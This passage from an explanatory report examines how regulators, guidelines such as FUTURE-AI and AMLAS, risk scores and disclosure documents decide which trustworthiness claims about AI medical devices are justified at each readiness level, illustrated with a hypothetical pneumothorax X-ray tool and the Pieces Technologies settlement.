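The FDA is already trying a version of this in a pilot for digital health devices, Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO), announced in December 2025. Participating makers can supply certain devices without the usual premarket authorisation while they collect data on real patients. The FDA planned to choose up to about ten makers in each of four areas: less severe heart, kidney and metabolic disease; more severe forms of the same diseases; musculoskeletal conditions; and mental health. The pilot is tied to a Medicare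 programme that pays for results in chronic disease.

One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive. Such a product could be at level 7 on the clinical scale without authorisation.

TEMPO should show whether companies can collect usable data while treating patients, and how the FDA responds when the data are bad. Without a comparison group, it is less likely to show whether the devices work better than ordinary care, since many people with depression or back pain improve over a few months anyway. The FDA has also selected the companies from volunteers, so they may be more careful than the average maker.

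### The law in December 2026

**United States.** Lenz thinks the discussion paper's ideas for testing before sale fit within the FDA's existing powers, but its ideas for control after sale may need new ones. The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024. It published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life in January 2025, which was still a draft when Yoo and Bailey summarised it that autumn in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. RAPS reported that one group complained in its comments that the draft encourages monitoring without requiring it. Finalising the guidance would not by itself change that, because FDA guidance doesn't create legal duties.

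In the European Union, the 2017 device regulation applies in full and already requires makers to monitor their products after sale. The AI Act will add duties on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy for AI devices that need a notified body, which would include the pneumothorax tool. These duties were due to apply from August 2027, but the 2026 "digital omnibus", a law that amended the Act, postponed them to 2 August 2028.

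The AI Act's requirements in their present form may never apply to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device regulation that would take medical devices out of the part of the AI Act that applies directly to products. Requirements for AI would come through the device rules instead. The proposal would also remove the five-year limit on certificates and allow some software into lower risk classes. Supporters say it would end duplicated paperwork. For hospitals, the risk is that an AI tool in a lower class might get less outside scrutiny than it does today. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree before the proposal becomes law.

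**United Kingdom.** Great Britain still regulates medical devices under rules from 2002, which put some diagnostic software in the lowest class and let its maker declare conformity without an outside assessment. Since June 2025, stricter rules have required makers to collect and review data on how their devices perform after sale and to report serious incidents sooner. The government plans to move riskier software into higher classes, give devices authorised by certain foreign regulators a quicker route to market, and keep accepting CE marks. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission to advise it on a new framework for AI in healthcare.

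## Which trustworthiness claims are justified at which level

Authorisation determines whether a company may sell a device, but a hospital still has to decide which of the company's claims to believe. The same device can have strong evidence for one claim and none for another. At level 5, the pneumothorax tool's sensitivity is well measured, but nobody has observed radiologists using it in routine work.

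### The FUTURE-AI recommendations

The FUTURE-AI guideline is a useful place to start because it sets different expectations for early and late tools. Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues (2025), in *FUTURE-AI*, published it in the *BMJ* after a two-year series of surveys and meetings that ended with 117 experts from 50 countries. It has six principles:

- Fairness: the tool performs equally well, or nearly so, for different groups of patients.
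- Universality: it works outside the place where its developers built it, with new patients, users and hospitals.
- Traceability: people can document and monitor it from development to routine use.
- Usability: its users can achieve a clinical goal efficiently and safely.
- Robustness: it stays accurate when the input data vary, for instance because a hospital has a different scanner.
- Explainability: it gives clinically meaningful information about the logic behind its output.

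The fairness principle became more lenient during drafting. The 2023 preprint, by Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, called for the same performance across groups. The published version keeps that aim but says perfect fairness may be impossible, and accepts "highly similar" performance as fair. It sets no threshold for this, so each manufacturer has to choose a margin and justify it.

Thirty recommendations fall under the principles and a "general" heading. The experts rated each one twice, once for research or proof-of-concept tools and once for tools meant for clinical use.

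| Research tool | Deployable tool | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly recommended | Highly recommended | 13 | Define the intended use; list possible sources of bias; test on external data; protect privacy |
| Recommended | Highly recommended | 13 | Evaluate bias and correct it where necessary; show that the tool works locally; train users; evaluate clinical usefulness and safety; keep a log of use |
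| Recommended | Recommended | 4 | Record patients' attributes, such as age and sex; test explanations with users |

Nine of the 13 items that become stricter are about traceability or usability. Most of them need a nearly finished product, real users or a working hospital, which a research team may not have.

Even for research tools, FUTURE-AI highly recommends all three robustness items and testing on external data. A tool at level 4 on the clinical scale has had only internal validation, so it falls short of what the guideline expects from research. Oddly, the guideline highly recommends evaluating bias in deployable tools, but only "recommends" recording the attributes that make this possible. One reason may be privacy, since Lekadir and colleagues want patients' consent and a check on the risk of identifying them.

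*A glossary of main terms used in the FUTURE-AI guideline* puts proof-of-concept tools at readiness levels 1 to 4 and deployable tools at 5 to 9. This split matches the boundary between low and middle readiness, although the glossary does not use the clinical scale. A tool can reach clinical level 5 on archived images alone, so it may get there without completing several of the stricter items, such as evaluating users' experience.

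In the final vote, fewer than 5% of members disagreed with the recommendations. Most of the remaining disagreement was about how strongly to recommend them, so those ratings are the least settled part of the guideline. Expert agreement also doesn't show that tools that follow the recommendations are better. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a 2026 guide for dental and facial imaging, uses FUTURE-AI mainly to anticipate what a system will need as it approaches clinical use, because the field has little evidence from live use.

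### Process claims, plans and system claims

Nearly all the recommendations are actions for a team to take, such as defining, evaluating or implementing something. A team that follows them can truthfully make claims about what it did, such as "we tested for bias", but it can't yet claim that the tool is fair.

A process claim describes what people did, and an auditor can check it against their records. A system claim describes the tool itself, so it needs test results good enough to support it. A plan describes what people intend to do. Early projects can often make process claims and plans, but few system claims.

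Suppose the 100 collapsed lungs in the X-ray tool's internal test came from 60 men and 40 women, and the tool detected 57 and 38 of them. Its sensitivity was 95% in both groups, so the maker can say that it compared men and women and found no difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference still includes a sensitivity about 12 percentage points lower in women. To rule out a gap of more than 5 points, assuming the true sensitivity is about 90% in both groups, the maker would need about 277 men and 277 women with a collapsed lung.

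A process claim can also hide a bad result. A maker could truthfully say "We tested for bias" even if the tool had missed twice as many collapsed lungs in women as in men, so makers should always report the result along with the test. The study of 519 FDA summaries has the same limitation, because it counted such comparisons regardless of their results.

Plans are the easiest claims to make, and "performance will be monitored" gives almost no information. A useful plan specifies who will check what, how often, and what result would make them switch the tool off. It must also be feasible. For example, a single emergency department sees too few patients with collapsed lungs to detect a modest fall in sensitivity within a month.

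The FUTURE-AI glossary uses "responsible AI" to refer mainly to the conduct and methods of the people who develop, evaluate and manage a tool, and "trustworthy AI" to refer to the tool's characteristics and how patients, clinicians and others perceive them. By these definitions, a team can show that it has worked responsibly long before it can show that its tool is trustworthy.

### How an assurance case works

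An assurance case sets out the reasoning from evidence to claim so that other people can look for gaps. Its author breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test. For one branch of the pneumothorax tool's case, the parts would be:

- Claim: the tool finds at least 85% of collapsed lungs on adult emergency X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data.
- Evidence: it found 270 of 300 in archived X-rays from three such hospitals, with a confidence interval of about 86% to 93%.
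- Argument: the whole interval is above 85%, and the three hospitals resemble those that will buy the tool.
- Assumption: the buyers' scanners produce similar images.
- Doubt: many of the 300 patients may already have had chest drains, which would make their X-rays easier to recognise.

The doubt matters as much as the rest, because it could undermine the claim for untreated patients.

A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Researchers at the University of York adapted the method to machine learning. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

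1. Scoping: the team works out how the model could contribute to the hazards of the whole system, and which safety requirements it must therefore meet.
2. Requirements: the team turns these into something measurable. For a car that must locate pedestrians near a crossing, one requirement is that the box the model draws around a person is at most 10% larger than necessary.
3. Data: the team specifies, collects and checks the data for training and testing.
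4. Learning: the team builds the model and tests it during development.
5. Verification: the team checks the model against the requirements with data not used in training, and shows that this work was independent of the model's development.
6. Deployment: the team connects the model to the full system, tests it in realistic situations and arranges to monitor it.

Each stage ends with a written argument for that part of the case. A failure at a later stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If verification shows that the X-ray model misses small collapses, for example, the team may need more images or a narrower intended use.

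In their method, Hawkins and colleagues assume that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct, and leave it to a wider safety case to show this. If the manufacturer's list of hazards omits the risk that radiologists become less careful when no alert appears, the tool could still cause harm even if every later stage is carried out perfectly.

Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the AMLAS Methodology for Application in Healthcare*, consulted manufacturers and judged the method useful for healthcare but in need of supplementary guidance. Ibrahim Habli helped to write both AMLAS and the review, so the review was not independent. NHS Digital later published the supplementary guidance as *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*. It warns that a high-performing model may still be unsafe, because it can score well on typical cases and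 miss rare forms of a disease. It recommends involving clinicians in finding hazards and adding explicit requirements on bias and drift. It also advises asking for clear evidence if a manufacturer says it can monitor a tool's safety without the hospital's help.

A full case takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for a car's pedestrian braking system, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the AMLAS process generates. This would be excessive for a prototype, but a team can write a one-page case in an afternoon. Bias is the greater danger at any length, because the maker usually writes the case and wants it to succeed. Someone outside the team should therefore add to the list of doubts. FUTURE-AI's experts considered requiring third parties to conduct clinical evaluations but decided this was impractical at scale.

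### The X-ray tool's case at level 4 and level 8

Suppose the maker's main claim is that the tool gets adults with a collapsed lung treated sooner in emergency departments, without unacceptable harm to anyone else. Seven smaller claims support this claim. The trial result and some other details at level 8 are invented for this example.

| Supporting claim | Evidence at level 4 | Evidence at level 8 |
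|---|---|---|
| The safety requirements cover the main hazards | Radiologists and engineers have drawn up a first list | The list now includes problems from silent running and the pilot |
| The data represent the intended patients | Partial: one hospital's X-rays, many showing chest drains | X-rays from three more hospitals, with separate results for patients without drains |
| The model is accurate enough at other hospitals | **Empty** | It found 270 of 300 collapsed lungs in the outside hospitals' archives |
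| The tool receives every X-ray and responds in time | **Empty** | A second silent run, after engineers fixed the unreadable files and evening delays |
| Radiologists act on alerts and stay careful when there is none | **Empty** | A supervised pilot, and a reading test with planted errors |
| Patients get treatment sooner and nobody else waits dangerously long | **Empty** | A randomised trial: 70% treated within two hours with the tool and 60% without, with no measurable delay for others |
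| The tool keeps meeting its requirements in use | **Empty**, apart from a plan | Partial: records from the trial period only |

At level 4 the main claim has almost no support, because five of the seven branches have no results. The maker can still defend a much smaller claim, that the model found 95 of 100 collapsed lungs in held-back X-rays from its own hospital. The team can also use the empty branches to plan its next studies. Testing accuracy at other hospitals would cost the least, and a poor result there would save the cost of the remaining studies.

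At level 8 the case is much stronger, but it assumes that a radiologist reads every X-ray within a few hours, whether or not the tool flags it. If a hospital left unflagged X-rays until the morning to save money, a patient whose collapsed lung the tool had missed could wait all night. The trial would no longer support the claim at that hospital, even with identical software. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want teams to monitor the key assumptions during use and plan what to do if one fails. They also want teams to repeat the deployment stage for every update.

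### Claims at low, middle and high readiness

The tables below extend this reasoning to seven properties. The evidence columns draw on the clinical scale, FUTURE-AI and AMLAS. An asterisk marks the author's synthesis, which includes every cell in the two claims columns and the individually marked evidence cells. The division of FUTURE-AI's two stages among three readiness bands is also the author's synthesis. The example claims all concern the X-ray tool, and many of their details are invented.

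#### Low readiness (levels 1 to 4)

These claims are for level 4. At levels 1 to 3 there are few or no results to report.

| Property | Evidence expected | Strongest claim it supports* | Claim it does not support* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Internal validation | "Found 95 of 100 collapsed lungs in held-back X-rays from our own hospital" | "Finds 95% of collapsed lungs" |
| Robustness | A list of likely variations, and tests on varied images | "Accuracy barely changed when we blurred or darkened the test images" | "Works on other hospitals' scanners" |
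| Fairness | A list of possible biases, and a first comparison of groups | "We saw no difference between men and women, but could have missed a gap of 12 points" | "Works equally well for men and women" |
| Safety | A list of hazards, with requirements to control them | "We have identified these hazards and designed the tool to reduce them" | "Safe to use on patients" |
| Explainability | Discussions with users about whether they need explanations | "Radiologists wanted the suspicious area marked, and the tool marks it" | "The marking shows why the model raised the alert" |
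| Usability | Users' requirements, and reactions to a mock-up* | "Six radiologists understood the mock-up without help" | "Easy to use on a night shift" |
| Patient benefit | Records of how long patients wait now* | "Faster readings could help, because some patients wait for hours" | "Patients benefit" |

#### Middle readiness (levels 5 to 7)

| Property | Evidence expected | Strongest claim it supports* | Claim it does not support* |
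|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | External validation, then silent running | "Found 90% of collapsed lungs in three outside hospitals' archives, and 91% of those it processed live at one hospital" | "Will find 90% at any hospital" |
| Robustness | Tests at several sites, and a record of faults on live data | "Met its accuracy target on these four scanner models" | "Works on any scanner" |
| Fairness | Comparisons with enough patients in each group | "Sensitivity was 90% in men and in women, and a gap of more than 8 points is unlikely" | "Fair to all patients" |
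| Safety | A review of errors in silent running, and incident records from supervised use | "No serious incidents in a supervised pilot with 1,000 X-rays" | "Causes serious harm less than once in 1,000 X-rays" |
| Explainability | Tests of how explanations affect users' decisions | "Radiologists rejected more false alerts in a reading test when they saw the markings" | "Radiologists can tell when the tool is wrong" |
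| Usability | Observation of the intended users at work | "Radiologists opened most flagged X-rays within ten minutes during the pilot" | "Radiologists will still respond quickly after a year" |
| Patient benefit | Delays measured in silent running, and the first effects on care | "An alert could have led to an earlier reading for 28 of 50 patients" | "Patients get treatment sooner" |

As the safety row shows, a true statement about safety can easily mislead. If a pilot of 1,000 X-rays has no serious incidents, the true incident rate could still be as high as about one in 330, by the rule of three. The pilot would also include too few collapsed lungs to learn much from it about the harm caused by missed cases.

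#### High readiness (levels 8 and 9)

| Property | Evidence expected | Strongest claim it supports* | Claim it does not support* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Results from the trial, then regular checks against radiologists' final reports | "Version 3 found 90% of collapsed lungs in the trial and 89% in the following year" | "Version 4 will do as well" |
| Robustness | Monitoring through changes in equipment and patients | "Sensitivity stayed above 85% after two hospitals replaced their scanners" | "Performance will not drift" |
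| Fairness | Outcomes for each group of patients* | "Waiting times fell by similar amounts for men and women" | "Every group benefits equally" |
| Safety | Harms with and without the tool, incident reports and checks for missed cases | "Patients without an alert waited no longer, on average, than patients in the comparison group" | "Cannot harm a patient" |
| Explainability | A comparison of users with and without explanations* | "Radiologists who saw the markings overruled more false alerts in routine work" | "The markings reveal how the model reasons" |
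| Usability | Long-term records of how clinicians use and overrule the tool | "Radiologists still opened flagged X-rays first after a year" | "Needs no training" |
| Patient benefit | A comparison of outcomes with and without the tool | "In the trial, 70% of patients got treatment within two hours, compared with 60% without the tool" | "Fewer patients die" |

Reaching a readiness level does not by itself justify every claim in that level's table. A device could be at level 8 after a trial that never compared results for men and women, and its fairness claim would still belong in the table for low readiness. A buyer should therefore decide separately which level each claim belongs to.

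Claims of explainability gain the least support from a higher readiness level. A marked area in an image shows a radiologist where to look, but the model may have responded to something else, and a convincing marking can make a wrong alert more persuasive. FUTURE-AI lists testing explanations with users as only "recommended", even for deployable tools. Starke and colleagues cite evidence that physicians don't necessarily mind an unexplained system if it has been properly validated and they have other detailed information about it. For the pneumothorax tool, good accuracy figures are probably more useful to a radiologist than an elaborate explanation.

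### An ethical assessment at the design stage

Some useful work on trustworthiness is possible before there is anything to test. *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare* (Zicari, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes an assessment, early in the design phase, of a tool meant to explain the decisions of neural networks that classify images of skin lesions. Experts from fields including dermatology, computer science and ethics worked with the tool's designers and their managers to look for ethical, legal and technical problems that might arise once people used it. They chose open discussion over a fixed ethical checklist.

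The assessment could identify problems while the design was still easy to change. Lekadir and colleagues give skin colour as an example of a bias to look for in skin cancer detection. A team that considers this before training can collect enough images of darker skin and avoid the risk of having to start again after a trial. Zicari and colleagues found that involving outside experts early broadened the designers' view, which had centred on data and the application. They also recommend involving patients at every stage.

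The assessment supports the process claim that a varied group of experts looked for problems, and it provides a list of what they found and what the designers intend to do about it. It could not establish that the finished system would be accurate, fair or safe. The paper's abstract goes too far when it describes a method that "ensures" trustworthiness at this stage, because a team can foresee a bias and still fail to remove it. The paper is more careful where it recommends that designers treat the future system's aim as a claim to validate before deployment.

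### How risk changes the evidence needed

Evidence that justifies relying on one device may be far too little for another. The European research project CORE-MD developed a score to help makers and regulators decide how much clinical evidence an AI device needs before it goes on sale. The score, described in *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical device* (Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues, 2025), adds up points for four questions, and a higher total means more risk. The scores for the pneumothorax tool are one plausible reading of the paper's definitions.

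| Question | Lowest score (1) | Highest score (3) | X-ray tool at level 4 | X-ray tool at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How serious is the patient's situation? | Non-serious | Critical | 3 | 3 |
| What does the output do? | Informs | Diagnoses or treats | 2 | 2 |
| How widely have people tested it? | Broad external validation | Internal validation only | 3 | 1 |
| How easily can people understand and oversee it? | Easily | Not at all | 1 | 1 |
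| **Total (4 to 12)** | | | **9** | **7** |

Rademakers and colleagues recommend more extensive clinical evaluation before approval if the first two answers add up to 5 or more, or if the first three add up to 6 or more. The X-ray tool scores 5 on the first two questions, so it needs the more extensive evaluation at both levels.

The result depends heavily on the second question. The table gives the tool 2 points, for output that "drives" care, because an alert changes the order in which radiologists read X-rays. The maker might argue that the tool only informs radiologists, which would score 1. At level 5, the first two answers would then total 4 and the first three 5, so the tool would qualify for a lighter evaluation. At level 4 it still wouldn't, because weak validation would raise the total of the first three to 7. Rademakers and colleagues advise makers to consider the most critical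 way people might use a device, so the stricter score is safer.

The maker can't lower the score by promising that a radiologist will check the output, because the value of that check depends on the radiologist's experience, which is unknown. The project's experts thought there was not yet a reliable way to ensure that explanations help people recognise bad advice.

By contrast, suppose a program measures a heart chamber to inform the care of someone with a serious but stable disease. Its total score would be 3 on the first two questions and, with broad external validation, 4 on the first three. Level 5 evidence might be enough to sell it, provided the maker kept collecting data afterwards. If the maker had little evidence for a minority group, Rademakers and colleagues would want users and patients to know.

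Like the FDA's risk grid, the score combines the seriousness of the situation with what the output does. But it also counts missing validation as risk, so validating a device can lower its score while its hazards stay the same. This makes sense for deciding how much more evidence is needed, but a hospital shouldn't take a lower score as proof that the device's errors have become less harmful.

The score came from a small panel of clinical experts, with 33 in the first round of voting and 26 in the second. Most of those consulted (80%) supported using a score to guide evidence requirements. The score had no official status at publication, and Rademakers and colleagues say researchers still need to evaluate it. Their examples are useful, but the exact cut-offs are matters of judgement.

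People should want more evidence before relying on a device when its use is riskier, but the risk doesn't change what a given result shows. If software found 270 of 300 collapsed lungs, that result supports the same claim about accuracy whether the software reorders a queue of X-rays or reports them by itself. The result may be enough to justify piloting the queue tool, but it is far from enough to justify removing the radiologist.

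### When to call a device trustworthy

One view is that nobody should call a device trustworthy until its effects on patients are known. This view has some support from the FUTURE-AI glossary, which defines trustworthy AI as having "proven characteristics" such as efficacy, safety and fairness, and from experience with the Toronto kidney model. A team that had called that model trustworthy after its archive test would have been badly wrong, and a clinician might reasonably have taken the word as permission to rely on the model.

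Patient outcomes are the wrong threshold for some devices, such as software that only measures a heart chamber. Outcome evidence can also be incomplete. A trial may show an average benefit while one group does worse, and even the MASAI trial has not yet shown whether AI-supported screening affects deaths.

The opposing view is that trustworthiness has to be part of a project from the start, because some early decisions are very hard to reverse. The developers of Optum's biased software chose past costs as a stand-in for patients' medical needs before there was any product to evaluate. A team that never recorded patients' sex or ethnicity may be unable to test for bias later, because it can't always go back and ask. Waiting for a trial to expose such problems would be expensive and would harm some patients.

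This argument strongly supports starting work on trustworthiness early, but gives little support for calling a system trustworthy at that stage. The phrase "trustworthy by design" turns a claim about process, that the team considered safety and fairness, into a claim about the system. FUTURE-AI can support both starting the work early and applying the label later, because it highly recommends 13 items even for research tools, while its glossary reserves "trustworthy" for proven characteristics.

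The maker of the X-ray tool can reasonably begin hazard analysis and bias checks at level 1 and still leave the word "trustworthy" out of its material at level 4. It loses little by omitting the word, because it can still publish its test results, list of hazards and plan for the next study. Even at level 8, a hospital would learn more from the trial's waiting times than from the word "trustworthy".

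## How early-stage systems should state their limits

The maker of the pneumothorax tool has a good result at level 5 and wants a hospital to try the software on live X-rays. Several groups now have to make decisions based on what the maker tells them. They all need the same basic facts, though not all in the same form: what the tool is for, which data it was tested on, how well it did and what nobody has tested yet.

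### What each audience needs

Suppose 120 of the 300 collapsed lungs in the external test had no chest drain. The tool found 102 of these (85%), and 168 of the 180 with a drain (93%). Overall sensitivity is still 90%, but the tool is meant to find untreated patients, so every audience should see the 85% figure.

Researchers need enough detail to repeat the test or find fault with it, including the system's version, the threshold and the source of the labels. This detail is best reported in a paper that follows TRIPOD+AI. Buyers need the same detail, plus results for each hospital and scanner, the list of hazards and the name of the study's funder. They should have the important commitments written into the contract rather than rely on a brochure.

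The consent form should tell trial participants, briefly and in plain words, that the software is experimental, that it missed about one in seven untreated collapsed lungs in old X-rays, and that nobody knows yet whether it will help them. It should also say whether a radiologist will read their X-ray regardless of what the software does. Someone with a collapsed lung may be too ill to read the form, so the ethics committee is an important reader too.

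Radiologists at a pilot site need a card beside the screen, because they will not read a twelve-page report on a night shift. The card should list the few facts that affect what they do: about three in four alerts will be false, an X-ray without an alert may still show a collapsed lung, and the tool is not for use on children. It should also give the phone number of someone who can switch the alerts off.

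The public usually hears about an early-stage tool through a press release, often written by someone who did not run the test. An accurate release could read, "In a test on stored X-rays, the software found 85% of untreated collapsed lungs. No hospital has used it to care for patients." This is less exciting than "AI could save lives", but readers are unlikely to mistake it for news of a treatment.

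### What the law already requires

In the United States, eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions* requires the label of a device still being tested on people to state, in prescribed wording, that the device is investigational and that federal law restricts it to that use. The label or accompanying material must also describe the relevant hazards, adverse effects, warnings and precautions. Neither may represent the device as safe or effective for the purpose under investigation.

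A separate rule bars the sponsor, the investigators and anyone acting for them from making that claim anywhere else. It also bars them from promoting or test-marketing the device before the FDA has approved it for sale, and from charging more than they need to recover their costs. Both rules also apply to studies that need only an ethics board's approval.

The label and promotion rules might not apply to the pneumothorax tool if its pilot qualifies for the exemption for non-invasive diagnostic devices, which also removes most of the other rules. The exemption's own labelling conditions concern laboratory tests. Nobody would then have to print the caution, though other laws would still prohibit misleading labels and the sale of an unauthorised device.

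Makers can also show a product in public, including to hospital managers, before any regulator has authorised it. *Advertising and Promotion of Medical Devices* (2022), a set of training slides from the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI), cites a 1978 FDA policy under which a company may advertise or display a device while its 510(k) application is pending, but may not take orders for it. European law allows demonstrations at trade fairs if a visible sign explains that the device is not yet available.

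In the European Union, Article 7 of the 2017 device regulation bans claims that may mislead users or patients about a device's intended purpose, safety or performance. It covers text, names, trademarks and pictures, both on labels and in advertising. A maker breaks the rule by claiming a property the device lacks, creating a false impression about diagnosis or treatment, suggesting uses outside the assessed purpose, or failing to mention a likely risk. Calling the X-ray tool "NeverMiss" would be hard to defend, as would putting a child on the cover of a brochure for an adults-only product.

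The AI Act goes further by listing what the maker must disclose. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for a high-risk system must give its intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the metrics used, and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. They must also describe foreseeable risks to health, including those from predictable misuse, and the arrangements for human oversight. These duties will not apply to medical devices before August 2028, and may never apply in this form. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a product's release, when descriptions of early-stage systems are most likely to be too generous.

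A maker could comply with Article 13 without reporting confidence intervals or the number of cases tested. The article requires results for particular groups of patients only "when appropriate". None of these laws requires a maker to state a readiness level or list what remains untested.

### TRL Cards, model cards and source attributes

Several voluntary documents record some of a system's limits, but only the TRL Card of Lavin and colleagues is built around a readiness level. A team starts the card when the project passes its first review and adds to it at each later review. The card contains project information, such as the owners, the reviewers and the versions of the code, model and data. It also contains knowledge that developers tend not to write down, such as the model's assumptions, biases in the data and unusual cases.

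The example card for the neuropathology copilot states limits that a hospital would want to know. Changing the source of the images means retraining the whole model, a human expert must take part, and nobody has validated the tool for other diseases. But the card gives its accuracy figure without an uncertainty interval or a number of cases, and the details are in a linked report. It is also an internal document, so a hospital would see it only if the developer shared it.

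A model card is a short document that accompanies a released model and is written for people outside the development team. It gives the model's intended use, the data behind it, and its performance for different groups and conditions. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Lavin and colleagues consider them useful for simple image classifiers but too simplistic for language models in fields where mistakes have serious consequences.

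The Coalition for Health AI, an American non-profit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, has adapted the model card for healthcare. Its applied model card, which it compares to a nutrition label, covers the developer, intended use and patients, performance, known risks and biases, out-of-scope uses, and maintenance. The coalition designed the card partly to help companies meet a federal disclosure requirement that is about to end.

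From January 2025, a company that supplied a predictive tool as part of certified electronic health record software had to give users 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These included who had built and paid for the tool, its known limits, the data it learned from, and how the developer had validated it and would monitor it. On 26 October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised a rule that ends this requirement on 28 December.

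The final rule is milder overall than the one ONC proposed in December 2025. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes it as significantly scaled back. It removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria, whereas the proposal would have removed 34, according to Covington's *HHS proposes changes to the health IT certification program* (2026). The final rule still drops the AI disclosures, as proposed.

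ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and a federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the change. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital committees that choose, buy and oversee software, so it mattered little whether clinicians opened the disclosures during care.

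The objectors have the better argument about who reads these documents, and ONC's point about the FDA is weak for tools the FDA does not review, such as Epic's original sepsis model. But the Epic case also shows how little disclosure can do by itself. Epic could have satisfied the rule with a complete set of source attributes that included its own AUROC, which was far higher than the one outside researchers measured.

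The X-ray tool would probably have fallen outside the requirement anyway if its maker sold it separately from the hospital's record software. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to put the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts and ask for them again with each update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and is less likely to have anyone who can assess the answers.

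| Document | Main readers | Useful contents | Main weakness | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL Card | The developer's own staff and reviewers | Readiness level, assumptions, unusual cases | Outsiders may never see it | Voluntary |
| Model card | People who use or build on a model | Intended use, results for different groups | No readiness level | Voluntary |
| Coalition for Health AI's card | Hospitals | Known risks, out-of-scope uses, maintenance | The developer fills it in | Voluntary |
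| US source attributes | Users of certified record software | Funding, validation, monitoring plan | Nobody outside has to check the results | Required until 28 December |
| AI Act instructions | Hospitals | Expected accuracy, foreseeable risks, human oversight | No duty to list what is untested | Not yet in force for medical devices |

### The Pieces Technologies settlement

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals software for drafting summaries of patients' conditions and treatment, was in a legal dispute over what its claimed error rate meant. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations (false or misleading statements produced by the model) and below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number, for "severe"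 ones.

After an investigation, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company on 18 September 2024. The state alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the accuracy and safety of its products. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company patients' data in real time. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) explains that the state relied on its law against deceptive trade practices. A consumer protection law like this can apply to the advertising of software even if the software does not count as a medical device.

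Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its rate. In a statement in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company accused the state of misrepresenting the agreement in its press release. It said the agreement concerned only how Pieces reported hallucinations and did not mention safety. It also pointed out that the industry had no standard way to classify the severity of such errors in summaries of hospital care.

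The agreement included no fine. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a measure of its generative products' output, it must explain what the measure means and how it calculated it, unless an independent auditor supports the claim. It must also give customers the following information:

- the types of data and models used in training
- the products' intended purpose
- known or reasonably knowable limitations, including risks to patients and clinicians
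- misuses that make errors or harm more likely.

The case was settled, so no court decided whether the advertised rate was true. But the company's point about the lack of a standard is a good reason to publish a definition next to the rate. A hospital could not interpret "severe" without knowing who judged the errors and by what rule. It also needed to know whether the rate was per summary or per sentence, since a summary may contain dozens of sentences.

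By the rule of three, reviewers would also have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors to put the upper 95% confidence limit at 1 in 100,000. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough to check. But if the rate was per summary and each took a reviewer five minutes, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours. A buyer who sees a rate this low should first ask how many outputs reviewers checked.

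### What patients take from a label

Accurate disclosure might still fail, because people may give most weight to the least informative part. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* with 340 American adults who had recently seen a doctor. Participants imagined that their doctor had recommended a smartwatch app to detect an irregular heartbeat. They compared 16 pairs of labels and, for each pair, chose the device they would trust more and the one they would rather use.

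| Change to the label | Effect on the chance of being trusted, in percentage points | Effect on the chance of being accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval mentioned | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| High performance instead of low | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| Oversight by a healthcare provider mentioned | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Added value over usual care mentioned | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Patients opt in to data sharing instead of opting out | +9.0 | +10.9 |
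| Expert endorsement mentioned | +7.3 | +9.0 |
| External validation instead of internal | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Proactive safety audits instead of reactive ones | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Regulatory approval increased trust most. Whether validation was internal or external hardly affected trust, although this difference separates level 4 from level 5 on the clinical scale.

The comparison is somewhat biased against validation, because some labels left out approval but every label described some kind of testing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that words such as "tested and evaluated" may have reassured people in both versions. Participants also knew their doctor had recommended the device, so they may have assumed someone had already checked the technical details.

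In a second experiment, the same people rated labels one at a time. Mentioning regulatory approval roughly doubled the odds that they gave a label a higher rating for providing all the information they needed. It also made them less inclined to seek a second opinion. In the first experiment, approval had a stronger effect on people who were better at reading health information, so educated audiences also seem prone to giving it too much weight.

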